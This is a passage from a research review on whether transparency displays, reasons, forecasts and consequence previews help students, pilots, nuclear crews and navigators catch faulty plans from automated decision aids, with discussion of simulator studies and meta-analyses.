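In the first experiment, adding a short reason to a suggestion raised correct rejection by 35 points and hardly changed correct acceptance. Sensitivity also rose, so people were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones rather than just rejecting more of them. A message that mentioned fog probably reminded them of what the commander had said about fog.

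Individual scores show how large the change was. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had received no reasons. Of the 17 who accepted none, 15 had received reasons, with or without the age of the report.

The instructions may have made the baseline unusually low. In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the current one, so anyone who believed this could accept every detour without much worry. Giving participants a reason may have been so effective partly because they otherwise had little motive to refuse.

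#### What the age of the report took away

Adding the age of the report brought correct rejection back down to 56%. The researchers had not explained how to use the age, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent.

Too much reading is a less likely explanation, because the age added only a few words and overall decision times hardly changed. Participants in this group also rated their trust in the agent at 61.6 on a scale from 12 to 84. Those who received the reason alone caught the most errors and gave the lowest trust ratings, at 54.4.

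#### When people could see both routes

In the second experiment, adding a reason made almost no difference. Participants without one already refused 83% of wrong suggestions, which left less room for improvement. Adding the age of the report lowered the refusal rate by about ten points, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Participants who were given the report's age also spotted about 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with about 48 for those given only the reason, so the extra detail may have drawn attention away from other work.

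Wright and colleagues take the improvement between experiments, from 46% to 83% without reasons, as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. The drop in correct acceptances from 93% to 69% suggests a more cautious reading. The average total score also fell slightly, from 14.1 to 13.2 correct decisions out of 18. Sensitivity was nearly the same in both experiments, but the bias changed from agreeing to refusing. People with both routes on the map seem to have become more sceptical of detours, but not much better at telling good ones from bad ones. The comparison between the experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the experiments.

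### Local and global previews

*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee) tested a preview of consequences instead of reasons. Participants supervised four simulated aircraft that had to strike a series of targets at set times. Participants could ask to delay a strike, but one delay could make the aircraft late for its remaining targets.

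In a first experiment with 12 participants, one display laid out the next 15 minutes as a timeline. Another highlighted periods when two or more aircraft would need attention at once and recommended which strike to delay. The two worked equally well when participants had to handle seven unexpected changes. With 13 changes, participants who received recommendations did worse.

The recommendations often solved one conflict by creating another, and the display did not show this. Participants kept requesting delays to resolve conflicts that might never happen and neglected more urgent work. The highlighting probably made this worse by drawing attention to busy periods, which could be managed, and away from late arrivals, which guaranteed a missed target.

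Cummings and colleagues then added a preview that let operators tick a box beside a target to see how a delay would change the schedule before they requested it. In one of their examples, an aircraft is due to reach one low-priority target late and also has three timing conflicts. Delaying one strike would remove one of the conflicts but make the aircraft late for a high-priority target as well. An operator who saw only the conflicts would request the delay, but the preview gives them a good reason not to.

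The second experiment compared three versions with 15 participants. One had only the timeline, one added a local preview of the effects on the aircraft in question, and one added a wider preview of the effects on all four aircraft. The local preview produced better overall scores than the other two versions, whether there were few or many unexpected changes. The wider preview was no better than the timeline alone.

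The wider preview gave a more complete forecast, because delaying one aircraft can cause a conflict with another. But operators had to examine four diagrams to understand one decision. They switched the wider preview on and off about 18 times on average, compared with about nine for the local version, apparently because they had trouble seeing what a delay would change.

A forecast may therefore be more useful if it leaves out real consequences that seldom affect which decision is best. Cummings and colleagues warn that this shortcut could fail where the omitted consequences often do affect it. If the main danger of a delay were a collision with another aircraft, a preview of only one aircraft's schedule could make a dangerous plan look harmless.

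These results are only indirect evidence about catching faulty plans, because the operators were previewing their own requests and the researchers did not plant errors. The score reflected targets destroyed and follow-up images taken, so it doesn't measure how many bad delays people considered and rejected. Both experiments were also very small. Still, they show that the same preview can help or make no difference depending on how much of the schedule it covers, which a comparison between "low" and "high" transparency would not reveal.

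### The conditions compared

The table separates each condition's effect on performance from its effect on the value of the display. "Benefit" means the advantage of a fuller display over a sparser one.

| Condition | Effect on performance | Effect on the display's benefit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | Fewer errors caught | No sign that the display offsets the loss | Moderate, from one task |
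| Competing tasks | Less accurate use of advice | No sign that the display offsets the loss | Moderate, from one task |
| More reliable advice | More right plans accepted, and possibly fewer errors caught | Smaller for right plans, none for wrong plans | Moderate for right plans, weak for wrong plans |
| Higher stakes | More errors caught in one experiment | No clear change, though people with the fuller display checked less | Weak, with small sums of money |
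| Lower stated confidence | More refusals of right and wrong plans | Little or no change | Moderate, from one experiment |
| No recommendation | Fewer right choices | Possibly smaller | Good for performance, weak for the benefit |
| Ambiguous detail | Fewer errors caught when people saw one route | Most of the gain from giving reasons disappears | Moderate for one route, weak for two |
| More information about the alternative | More refusals of right and wrong plans | Reasons add little | Weak, from a comparison between experiments |
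| Preview limited to one aircraft | Better overall scores | Larger than with a preview of all four | Weak, with 15 people and no planted errors |

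## Simulator studies with pilots, controllers and plant operators

Experienced operators can judge a plan against things that no display shows, such as how quickly a Texas thunderstorm can grow. The students in the vehicle experiments had only the map and whatever else the researchers put on the screen. Even so, many airline pilots accepted faulty plans in two simulator studies, which suggests that experience is not always enough to catch them.

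### Conflicts hidden in a clearance

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, called clearances, and the pilots had to decide whether to let the automation act on them. Each descent contained a different conflict, which a pilot had to notice to refuse the proposed action or step in.

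The conflicts were of the types that Olson and Sarter (1999) had described in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* after surveying pilots. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is faulty. It may break another rule or limit on the flight, or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, for example by doing more or less than the pilot intended.

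Pilots often missed the conflicts and so allowed actions they should have stopped, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

A change of runway shows why extra actions are so hard to notice. Olson explains that on the Boeing 757, entering a new landing runway makes the flight management computer delete every altitude restriction on the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller will expect the aircraft to keep to the old restrictions.

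A pilot who enters the parallel runway looks for the new runway on the display and finds it. Nothing prompts the pilot to check the altitude restrictions, because the pilot didn't ask to change them. The same quick look would have caught the fault if the automation had kept the old runway. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments and instead check particular ones to confirm what they expect. Pilots who check this way are good at noticing when the automation leaves out an action, but poor at noticing when it does something nobody asked for.

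Olson reports that nearly 25% of pilots who opened a computer page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The computer also shows only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot has to suspect a problem, remember which page would reveal it, and then pick out the relevant figure.

A consequence display could list everything that approval would change, including the deleted altitude restrictions, so the pilot would not have to guess which side effects to look for. But the list would need to make unexpected changes stand out, because the page that so many pilots misread already contained the relevant facts.

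The experiment also compared graphical displays with text. Olson's summary of his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), attributes missed conflicts partly to the type of conflict, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. It does not list display format as a factor, so it gives no particular reason to expect that a graphical display alone would prevent missed conflicts.

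High trust in controllers is an understandable cause, because a pilot who assumes that a clearance is sensible has little reason to question it. Low trust in the automation is a more surprising one, since pilots who distrust a system ought to check it more. These pilots may have known the automation less well and been worse at predicting what it would do. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts partly to pilots' difficulty in anticipating the system's behaviour and partly to its poor feedback.

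Every descent contained a conflict, so pilots probably detected a larger share than they would in ordinary flying, where such conflicts are rare. With no conflict-free descents for comparison, it is also hard to tell whether the pilots who caught more conflicts were better at spotting them or just more inclined to suspect one.

### An early suggestion from a flight planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight. For every route, the tool showed the arrival time, remaining fuel, distance and forecast turbulence. All the pilots could therefore see each route's consequences, and the researchers varied how much the computer helped choose the route.

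Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, point by point. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer automatically suggested a route at the start of each case, and they could still sketch routes or request others.

The third of the four cases was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The better choice was to go west, but the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms, which could grow and merge. It did so because the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. The forecast showed no turbulence or rain on that route, so the tool's figures supported the plan.

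| Pilots, of ten in each group | Sketching only | Computer routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's acceptable northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took a fuel-efficient northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically worked out routes in more than one direction in the third case, more than in either of the other groups, yet four of them chose the poor route. Several drew a western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's suggestion without checking it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

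The display may have contributed to this mistake by making some consequences much easier to compare than others. It showed the turbulence on the western route but not how likely the storms beside the eastern route were to move or grow. The pilots had to judge that from their own knowledge of the weather, and Layton and colleagues found no sign that those who had the computer's suggestion did so.

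#### How sketching changed what pilots noticed

The first case suggests how the order of work can matter. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg in turn. At one point they could either turn towards the destination or stay north of a storm for longer. To choose, they zoomed in on that part of the map, where they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. Six of the ten took a wider path.

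Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at all of it on a national map and decided it was fine. They could have opened the same close-up view but did not need to. Their choice did no harm here, because both paths were reasonable. Layton and colleagues admit they had made the same oversight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but had not realised that this would affect the first case.

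Sketching had disadvantages too. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind display. In the third case, one pilot went round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required, and another drew the poor eastern route without help from the computer.

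The difference in the third case could also be due to chance. If the version of the tool made no difference, a gap as large as one pilot in ten against four in ten would still appear in about three experiments out of ten. The first case, where the gap was two against nine, gives stronger evidence that suggestions change how pilots plan. The evidence that suggestions lead pilots to accept bad plans comes from only one storm and a few pilots.

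### One proposal or several

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could offer the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose one. A later helicopter study, which used a different task, compared a single proposal with a set of alternatives.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022), ten military helicopter pilots flew transport missions in a simulator with three uninhabited aircraft scouting for them. Other units sometimes asked to borrow one of the aircraft, and the pilot had to fit each request into the mission plan. On two missions the pilot did this by hand. On two others a planning agent offered a range of workable plans without ranking them, and on the remaining two it proposed the plan it rated best, which the pilot could confirm or change.

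Both kinds of help let the pilot see how a plan would affect the mission, including how long the borrowed aircraft would be away and which later tasks it would delay. The comparison is therefore more about the number of plans offered than the information about their consequences.

| | By hand | Alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
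| Workload rating (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in recalling aircraft positions, compared with planning by hand | – | 3% smaller | 25% larger |

To test situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation without warning and asked pilots to mark the three aircraft on an empty map. The pilots were least accurate after working with a single proposal. They also drew the largest areas of uncertainty around their marks in that condition, so they seem to have known they had lost track of the aircraft.

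Roth and Schulte think choosing a plan helps pilots remember the plan and the reasons for it. This fits the flight planner results, where pilots who built a route leg by leg saw details that others missed. A single proposal saved only about one second compared with the alternatives, which may not justify using it if the pilot has to supervise the plan afterwards.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper first describes its results as statistically non-significant trends, but later calls some of the same differences significant. The researchers also didn't deliberately include any faulty plans, so worse recall of the aircraft's positions doesn't show that the pilots would have approved more faulty plans.

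### How a success probability changed checking

A NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, came closer to testing a forecast by itself. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, they had to find landing sites for six aircraft at once under time pressure, and a flight planner recommended a diversion airport for each aircraft.

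The simplest display gave the recommended airport and runway with basic facts such as runway length and distance. A second display added the probability that the aircraft would land successfully on the first attempt, for example 55%. A third added the reasons for that probability, such as conditions on the way or during the approach. The effect of the forecast is easier to see here than in most of the student experiments, which added reasons before the forecast or together with it.

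The best available option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft, but only a 40% to 65% chance for the other half. In this study, "success" meant landing without having to break off the approach, so a failed attempt would not necessarily be a crash.

The researchers recorded whether pilots opened the airport's weather report or approach charts, which contained the data behind the recommendation. They also recorded whether pilots looked into any other airport.

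| | No probability shown | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the data behind the recommendation, safer landing | 62% | 28–34% |
| Opened the data behind the recommendation, riskier landing | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at another airport, safer landing | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at another airport, riskier landing | 73% | 76–78% |

Once pilots could see a success probability, they opened the underlying data much less often. Also showing the reasons for it made little further difference. The pilots became more selective too, looking for other airports about twice as often when the forecast was poor as when it was good. A forecast can therefore help people decide where to spend limited time, as expected when checking takes effort.

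However, a plan can have a low chance of success and still be the best one available. The planner never had a better airport to offer, so its advice was equally sound for the safer and the riskier landings. The pilots treated a low probability as a reason to look for something better, which is sensible when a planner might have overlooked an option. But if the planner overestimated the chance of landing safely at a dangerous airport, pilots with the same habit would check that recommendation least.

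Sadler and colleagues gave the pilots no deliberately wrong advice, so it is unknown whether the pilots would have accepted it. They followed the planner's advice between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the display and the risk. According to the abstract, agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically reliable. Trust did rise reliably with transparency. By the planner's own estimates, more trust and less checking did no harm in this study, because the planner always recommended the best option it could find.

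The pilots' comments suggest that some checking was too much trouble. To evaluate a recommendation, they had to open separate menus for the weather reports and the charts. Many wanted the local weather permanently on the screen and the right chart alongside the recommendation. These changes would let a pilot compare the forecast with its source at a glance. One pilot also proposed a way of choosing airports that was effectively the one the planner already used, which suggests that the explanations had not made its method clear.

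Air traffic controllers face a similar decision when a computer recommends a way to keep two aircraft apart. Sadler and colleagues report that more transparency had no effect on trust in a 2014 experiment by Göritzlehner, Borst and colleagues on whether people accept such advisories. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues describe a task of this kind in which participants played a controller and accepted or refused each advisory. They don't list controllers among the expert participants in the studies they reviewed, so this is weak evidence about professional controllers. An overall acceptance rate would also be hard to interpret, because there are often several safe ways to separate two aircraft, and someone who refuses a sound advisory may just prefer another one.

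### Nuclear operators and automation that acts by itself

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. In their first two experiments, the automation operated individual parts of the plant and included interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level steady.

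The researchers showed the automation's activity next to the affected components on the plant displays. They also added displays for examining particular controllers and programs, and gave operators messages about what the automation was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, operators with these displays responded faster to faults, detected more deviations from normal operation and found the work less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

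In the third experiment, a plant-wide agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Two separate displays showed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and a history of earlier ones. Because the displays listed upcoming actions, this experiment came closest of the three to testing a consequence display. Operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often than operators without them. They did not complete the start-up any better, and their workload was about the same.

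One explanation is that the separate displays drew operators' attention away from the plant and toward the agent. An operator reading a list of planned steps may not notice that a pressure is drifting. In the first two experiments, much of the new information appeared beside the component it described, so operators looking at the automation were also looking at the plant.

The experiments can't establish that placement was the cause, because the kind of automation also changed. A controller that regulates one valve is easier to follow than an agent that runs the whole start-up. The first two experiments also included some dedicated displays, so separate displays are not always harmful. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers shouldn't assume transparency will help with agents just because it helps with simpler automation.

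The crews were supervising automation that was already acting, not approving a proposed plan. Approval may soon matter more in nuclear plants. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, describe a support system under development at Idaho National Laboratory that diagnoses faults and recommends actions but leaves operators to carry them out. They consider it an open question how much of the system's logic operators will need to understand.

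### Navigators who understood more but took longer

Ships' navigators face a related problem with systems that plan how to avoid collisions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Each of four displays gave a different combination of the system's decisions, its planned actions, its reasoning and the data it used.

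Navigators understood the situation better with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally made the task harder with every display, but with enough information about the system's reasoning, navigators understood it as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

The navigators also needed longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The extra time is worthwhile if the ships are still far apart, but it might be dangerous if the navigator has only a few seconds to act. The Australian students were usually faster with the fuller display because it did calculations for them, whereas the navigators only had more to read.

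The navigators were asked to interpret the system's plans, not to approve or refuse them. Understanding a plan better could help a navigator reject a dangerous manoeuvre, particularly if the system's estimate of another ship's course is wrong, but researchers would need to insert faulty manoeuvres into the plans to test this.

### Approving a plan or only watching one

The simulator studies asked for quite different decisions, and only some of them measured whether people caught errors.

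| Study | Participants | Their decision | Measure of catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sarter | 30 Boeing 757 pilots | Whether to allow the automation's actions | Conflicts detected |
| Layton and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Which route to fly | Poor route avoided |
| Roth and Schulte | 10 military pilots | Which plan to adopt | None |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 airline pilots | Whether to follow a recommended diversion | None |
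| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear crews | When to step in | Plant deviations detected |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | None, since they only interpreted the plans | None |

The two studies that gave pilots faulty proposals provide the most direct evidence about approval. They show that professionals approve faulty plans, and they suggest some reasons. But neither study compared a bare plan with the same plan plus its consequences. Layton and colleagues showed everyone the time and fuel figures, and Olson and Sarter compared ways of presenting a clearance. The studies therefore don't show how many more faults the pilots would have caught with a consequence display.

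The nuclear experiments compared displays and counted the problems operators detected, but those problems were in the plant's behaviour rather than in a plan. An operator detects a falling pressure by watching for a change over time, whereas refusing a plan requires imagining a change that hasn't happened. A display could easily help with one task and not the other, because a forecast is most useful before the event and a clear view of the plant is most useful during it.

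The wider literature is similarly mixed. Of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, six had people respond to proposals, five had them supervise automation and take over when necessary, and six had them only monitor it. A benefit found in a monitoring experiment may be weak evidence of a benefit for approval, even if the display and participants are similar.

### Professionals and students

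Most research on these questions uses students or other non-experts. Only four of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four used ordinary car drivers. Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 studies in an earlier pooled analysis of automation research included anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their own field.

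The pilots in the flight-planning study had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, but Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between experience and performance. This may be because the pilots had trouble using what they knew when they chose a route. In the thunderstorm case, all of them probably knew that a forecast can be wrong, and at least two who chose the eastern route said afterwards that the western one was better. Olson describes the same problem, which psychologists call inert knowledge, in pilots who have learned a procedure in training but can't recall it in flight.

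Expertise still changes what a display needs to contain. A pilot who sees a route between two storms can recognise the danger without a written warning, but a student would need one. But professionals also have habits that students lack. The 757 pilots checked only what they expected to change, which is efficient in normal flying. A beginner who checked everything would have been much slower, but might have noticed the missing altitude restrictions.

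Six of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions (60%) avoided the poor route, while students in one Australian experiment refused about 73% of wrong plans. These figures don't establish whether pilots are better or worse than students at catching bad plans. With only ten pilots making one decision each, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The faults also differed. The students could find an arithmetic error by looking at the map, while the pilots had to judge how far to believe a weather forecast.

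The two groups' responses are easier to compare than their scores. With fuller displays, the NASA pilots trusted the planner more and checked it less, and the Australian students trusted the Recommender more and became more willing to agree with it. The student experiments found no evidence that fuller displays led people to refuse more bad advice, and the NASA study did not test this.

### Realistic tasks and few participants

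A realistic simulator can reveal problems that a simple task leaves out. Asking students to choose between two vehicles would not have exposed the deleted altitude restrictions, because that task has no hidden side effects. Researchers could see pilots go back to the eastern route after rejecting the western one only because the task let them build and compare several plans. A few professionals working on a realistic problem may show more about how approval goes wrong than hundreds of students.

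Even these studies are only partly realistic. The NASA pilots were doing a ground operator's job that doesn't yet exist, without the pilots in the air and the air traffic controllers they would normally consult. People in a simulator also know that somebody is watching and something will probably go wrong. Even an accurate cockpit simulator doesn't reproduce the years of uneventful flights that lead pilots to expect a sound plan.

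The number of decisions matters as much as realism when measuring how much a display helps. Tatasciore and colleagues recruited 73 students for their first 2025 experiment because they calculated that this would give them a 95% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect on accuracy. Those students made nearly 11,000 decisions in total. The 30 airline pilots in the flight-planning study made 120 decisions across four cases, only one of which included a poor suggestion.

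Suppose a consequence display would raise the share of pilots who refuse a poor route from 60% to 75%. If each pilot sees just one such route, an experiment would need about 150 pilots with the display and 150 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few researchers could recruit 300 airline pilots. They could use fewer pilots by giving each one ten poor routes, but after the first two or three the pilots would start looking for the next and would no longer approve plans the way they do at work.

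## What reviews and pooled analyses conclude

Combining small experiments can partly make up for the shortage of professional participants, because chance errors in different experiments tend to cancel out. Some researchers who have combined transparency experiments report that fuller displays improve performance, while others find too little evidence to say so. They count quick responses, completed tasks and correct acceptances as performance, as well as catching faulty plans.

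### From 1,714 search results to six experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2000 and January 2021. Articles had to match a term for automation, a term for transparency or a similar concept, such as "observability", and a term for an effect on people, such as "workload". The search returned 1,714 articles, or 1,575 without duplicates. The reviewers kept 59 after reading titles and abstracts, and 17 after reading the full texts. All 17 were experiments in safety-critical settings that compared different degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness, workload or performance.

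Neither the search terms nor the entry criteria mentioned approval, which helps to explain why people responded to proposals in only six of the 17 experiments. The oldest experiment in the sample dates from 2014, so the sample omits both simulator studies that gave airline pilots faulty proposals. One appeared in 1994, before the search period. The other appeared in 2001, but it used the term "management by consent", so a search for "transparency" may not find it.

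Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or showed no effect, because some papers reported too few statistics for a pooled estimate. This kind of tally gives an experiment with 10 people as much weight as one with 176. It can also make a real benefit look inconsistent, because if ten experiments each have an even chance of detecting the benefit, about five will report no effect.

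Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no difference. Only one of the six experiments with proposals measured it. In that experiment, people answered more questions correctly during pauses in the simulation, but a rating scale showed no improvement. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the scale may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

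Better situation awareness is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Awareness may improve performance, but the association could also arise because people who are good at a task do well on both measures.

The findings on workload are more reassuring. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase, and none of the six with proposals did. In one of those two, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

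### What counted as better performance

From six experiments in which the automation made proposals, van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency improves performance without adding workload. However, those experiments measured quite different things.

| Task | Reported result with more transparency |
|---|---|
| Base defence (Mercado and colleagues) | More correct acceptances and more correct rejections |
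| Base defence, follow-up (Stowers and colleagues) | More correct responses |
| Australian vehicle task, 2021 experiment | More accurate decisions |
| Finding violations in plans for uninhabited aircraft | Faster checking, but no gain in accuracy |
| Resolving air traffic conflicts | Fewer conflicts between aircraft |
| Diverting aircraft (Sadler and colleagues) | Less checking of recommendations |

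Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the first three experiments in the table improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection, but in their detailed results they report the two separately only for the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. A rise in overall accuracy alone doesn't show that both improved. Other accounts of the base-defence follow-up do report more correct rejections. For the Australian task, the later analysis of six experiments found no reliable change.

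In the experiment on finding violations, participants' task was to look for faults in plans by checking them against constraints they already knew. More transparency made them faster but no more accurate.

It is also hard to judge whether less checking is good or bad. Van de Merwe and colleagues report it alongside the improvements in the experiment with diverted aircraft, but treat it as a decline in performance when nuclear operators check less. Either reading could be right, depending on whether the extra checks would have found a problem. The diversion experiment can't settle this because it contained no deliberately wrong advice.

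If correct rejection is the only measure, the favourable conclusion rests mainly on the two base-defence experiments. In both, people had information that the planner lacked, so the results may not extend to mistakes in the planner's own calculations.

### Why support for the transparency models is incomplete

Two reviews from 2020 examined whether experiments supported the models of what designers should display. In *Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft compared the three-level model of Chen and colleagues with a model by Lyons, which covers what a robot should communicate about itself, its task and its understanding of the people working with it. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the five experiments in this review gave some evidence that transparency helps people use automation more accurately. But more transparency didn't consistently improve performance, and pupil-size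 measurements in one experiment suggested that it could increase workload.

Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models. They added a dynamic version of the three-level model and the Coactive System Model, based on observability, predictability and directability. They examined five experiments and concluded that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

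This is difficult partly because experimenters put different content into the same level. If a level 3 display with forecasts works and one with only uncertainty notes doesn't, nobody can tell whether the model is right about level 3. Two displays with the same kind of content may also present it so differently that one works and the other fails.

The 17 experiments van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed also typically made fuller displays by adding information to sparser ones, so they mostly can't show whether a forecast would be enough without the reasons.

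Some parts of the models have hardly any supporting evidence. Eight of the 17 experiments used the three-level model and one used Lyons's, but none tested the Coactive System Model.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A meta-analysis combines numerical results from many experiments to estimate the size of an effect. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published one on transparency in 2023. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives their main results. Effect sizes usually express a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A negative effect on the error rate is an improvement.

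| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The overall reduction in errors (−0.99) is very large, but it mostly reflects routine tasks, which carry about 95% of the weight if that figure is a weighted average of the two beside it. The benefit when automation fails is less than half as large.

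If errors are normally distributed, an effect of 0.44 means that the average person with the fuller display makes fewer errors than about 67% of people without it. For routine tasks, the figure is about 85%. Neither figure translates directly into a rate of correct rejection. If that rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, an effect of 0.44 would raise it by about nine points. The pooled Australian experiments should have detected a gain that large, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless they concern different kinds of failure. Recovering from a failure can mean taking over from a machine that has stopped working properly, which is very different from spotting a bad plan in advance.

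The results for dependence are also puzzling. Short defines dependence as how often a person uses automation when it is available. In a plan-approval task, depending more on automation that is wrong would mean approving more bad plans, yet errors fell. The two estimates may come from different experiments, or people may have kept using the automation for the parts of the task it still did well. Treating the fall in errors as a rise in correct rejections would be risky without knowing which explanation is right.

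In another analysis, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. She sorted the comparisons by how many types of information the fuller display added. The simplest comparisons were between displays that differed by only one type, such as a plan with and without a forecast.

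In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pools ten studies that made this simple comparison. She reports that they don't support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. She also asks what would happen if designers added transparency to a new system, which is a harder question than whether it has helped on average.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose ten experiments give an average benefit of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and the true benefit varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average benefit is roughly

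0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.11 to 0.89.

The range for a new system has to include the variation between systems as well:

0.5 ± 2.31 × √(0.5² + 0.2²), or −0.74 to 1.74.

The multiplier is larger because ten experiments give only a rough idea of how much systems vary. Even if transparency helps on average, a particular display could make people worse at the task.

The two meta-analyses don't necessarily contradict each other. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent and colleagues' analysis but lists their basis for comparison as "not specified". Her own comparison was more uniform but covered only ten studies, which can easily be too few to confirm a moderate benefit. Displays that add several types of information may also have larger effects than displays that add one. Rajabiyazdi's measure of task performance doesn't separate correct acceptance from correct rejection, so it can't show whether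 a fuller display helps people catch errors.

Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a newer meta-analysis of experiments from 2000 to 2025, examines adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Transparency was only one of the conditions under which people's trust developed well, so these gains aren't estimates of what a consequence display would achieve.

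### The same experiments and the same laboratories

The reviews share experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. The two reviews from 2020 each covered five experiments, but two were the same, so together they covered eight. Van de Merwe and colleagues and Bhaskara's 2017 review both take their clearest result on correct rejection from the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. All five studies in the 2017 review came from the same group of Army researchers.

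Nine of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed were military, mostly involving uninhabited aircraft or support for ground troops. Civil defence, civil aviation and driving accounted for two each, and nuclear power and robotics for one each. Military planners often have missing or outdated reports, so notes about uncertainty may help them more than they would help operators in a factory where sensors measure everything that matters.

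The reviewers and the experimenters are also often the same people. Loft co-wrote one of the 2020 reviews and led the research project behind the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. Jamieson co-wrote the other review, ran the nuclear experiments with Skraaning and mentored Rajabiyazdi. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it hasn't stopped these researchers from publishing unfavourable results. But people who work together tend to reuse tasks and measures, so a weakness in a shared task can affect many experiments.

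Meta-analysis doesn't remove this problem. Counting the six Australian experiments as six independent tests would overstate how much is known about other tasks.

### Results that reviewers may never see

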